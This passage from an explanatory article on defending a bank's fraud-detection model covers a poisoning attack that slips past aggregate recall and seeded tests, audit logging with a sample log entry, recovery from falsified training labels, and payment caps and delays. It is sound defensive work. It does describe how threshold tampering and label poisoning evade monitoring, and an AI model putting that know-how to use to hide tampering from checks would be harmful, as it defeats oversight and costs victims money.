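| Value of missed fraud | €100,000 | €193,000 |

The money lost to missed fraud nearly doubles, yet recall by number of frauds falls by less than two percentage points, a drop that could easily be normal variation. The drop appears only after the victims complain. Seeded test cases would still pass, because the model would treat other customers as before.

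Measuring recall by value makes the attack easier to see. The bank can also look for unusual individual cases, such as customers whose payments to a new recipient grow every fortnight, or recipients who start to receive money from several unconnected customers. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025), which includes a case study on card fraud, describes a way to split a model's overall ranking score into contributions from groups of similar transactions. This could reveal a failure that affects one kind of payment, but payments from 30 randomly chosen victims may be spread across several groups.

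### What the log of commands must record

An *audit log* is a record of who did what in a system and when. For an unauthorised threshold change, the illustrative bank's log might contain this entry:

```
time             2026-11-11 02:14:07, server clock
identity         engineer-12, session 5521
command          bankml deploy
arguments        --model candidate-47
                 --service transfer-scoring
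                 --threshold 0.95
code version     deployment tool 88
data version     feature store 2026-11-10
result           accepted
live artifact    candidate-47, hash 8c1e...
approval         none
```

Investigators will later need each field in the entry. Without the arguments, the entry would show only that someone deployed candidate-47, and such deployments happen every week. The code version shows whether the tool had changed. For a training command, the data version identifies the exact table. The hash of the resulting artifact links the command to the file that scored payments.

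The log also needs to include failed commands, label edits and changes to permissions. Five denied commands from one account may be the work of an intruder exploring the system. Passwords and keys have to stay out of the recorded command arguments.

People who operate the pipeline must not be able to edit or delete log entries. Otherwise, an intruder with an operator's credential could raise the threshold, restore it and erase the record of both changes. The restriction also protects honest operators, because a log they could have altered can't help clear them of suspicion.

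The bank can immediately send each log entry to a separate system whose administrators have no role in the pipeline. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the bank should also store the latest hash somewhere else each day.

A program can then compare the log with the live settings every few minutes. If the live threshold is 0.95 but the last logged value is 0.80, someone has either changed it outside the logged process or prevented the log from recording the change.

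### Recovering from poisoned data

Suppose the bank discovers on a Wednesday that an intruder used a stolen credential five weeks ago to mark several hundred frauds in the training table as legitimate. The next retraining produced a weaker model, and recall has been about 60% since then. The bank cancels the stolen credential immediately and then works through six steps:

1. **Stop retraining.** Otherwise, the scheduler will train another model on the false labels on Sunday night. Before changing anything else, engineers save copies of the data, models and logs as evidence.
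2. **Restore a trusted model.** They choose the last one trained before the first false label, and restore the threshold, rules and feature settings that went with it. The release system normally rejects models this old, so two people have to approve an exception.
3. **Identify the affected data.** The log shows which records the stolen credential changed. The provenance records show which models learned from them.
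4. **Correct the labels.** Investigators restore the original verdicts where they have them and review the other cases again. Deleting the records would be quicker, but the next model would then have fewer examples of the very frauds that the intruder wanted to hide.
5. **Retrain and compare.** The new model runs beside the restored one for several days before it replaces it. The bank also has to correct the validation data, since false labels there could make a good model look bad.
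6. **Replace credentials.** The bank replaces every key and password that the intruder could have read, using computers that it knows are clean, and only then restarts the scheduler. The Trivy team missed some credentials after its first breach, and the attackers came back.

Restoring the old model alone would stop the extra losses for only a few days, because the false labels would still be in the training table and Sunday's run would produce another poisoned model. The labels would also lose influence slowly. With the weighting that Paladini and colleagues used, a five-week-old record still counts about 83% as much as a new one.

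Correcting the intruder's edits isn't enough either. The weakened detector missed 20 additional frauds a day, or about 700 in five weeks. The intruder didn't edit those records, but after a month the bank will label as legitimate any that customers haven't reported. To prevent this, the bank should suspend the default label for the whole period, score the accepted payments again with the restored model and review those it flags. A search for unusual records is unlikely to replace this work, because outlier detectors did so badly against CatBack.

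The restored model is a temporary measure, because fraud will have changed since the bank trained it. While it's in use, the bank can lower the threshold for flagging transactions and accept more false alarms. Some harm is permanent, since new credentials don't recover customers' payment histories that the intruder has already copied.

### Limits that work without the model

Some controls limit losses even when the model approves every fraudulent transaction. The payment system has to enforce these controls under different credentials from the model's, so that an intruder who can change the model's decision threshold can't also remove them.

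*Payment caps* limit how much a customer can send in a given period. Suppose the bank limits each customer to €1,000 a month in total payments to recipients they first paid less than 60 days ago. A thief with access to 30 accounts could take no more than €60,000 in two months, about a third of the €186,700 in the Italian experiment. A thief who made small payments for the first 60 days could take more afterwards.

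The cap also delays honest customers' large payments, such as those for a used car or a deposit on a flat. If 1% of the illustrative bank's transfers exceeded the cap, it would hold up 10,000 payments a month, about twice as many as the detector's 4,990 false alarms. Letting customers raise their own cap would reduce the inconvenience, but a thief with access to the account could raise it too unless the change took effect a day or two later.

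*Delays* give customers and investigators time to act. If the bank held first payments to a new recipient for 24 hours and sent a notice, a customer whose account a thief had taken over could cancel the transfer. This works only if the notice goes somewhere the thief doesn't control. Delays help less with scams, because a victim who still believes the scammer's story has no reason to cancel. They also hold up legitimate urgent payments, such as those to a landlord or a hospital.

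*Extra authentication* requires the customer to confirm a payment, for example on a separate device that displays the amount and recipient. It stops a thief who has only a password, but does little when a criminal has persuaded the customer to pay. Each additional step also makes some customers give up on legitimate payments and can exclude people without the required device.

In an emergency, a bank can stop a whole category of payments. German banks did this in August 2025 after noticing millions of suspicious direct debits from PayPal. TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze 'billions' in transactions* attributes the incident to a failure of PayPal's fraud system. It wasn't an attack on a model, but it shows how disruptive such a block can be, since it reportedly froze billions in transactions.

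The suspicious debits appeared in one week and the banks halted payments the following Monday, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. The 10 billion euro figure came from the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which didn't name its sources. PayPal described the problem as a temporary service interruption and said it had resolved it. Online merchants had to wait for money from genuine sales because the banks had stopped legitimate debits along with suspicious ones. A bank can prepare narrower blocks in advance, such as blocks on debits above a certain amount or from merchants the customer has never paid, and test how many legitimate payments each would stop.
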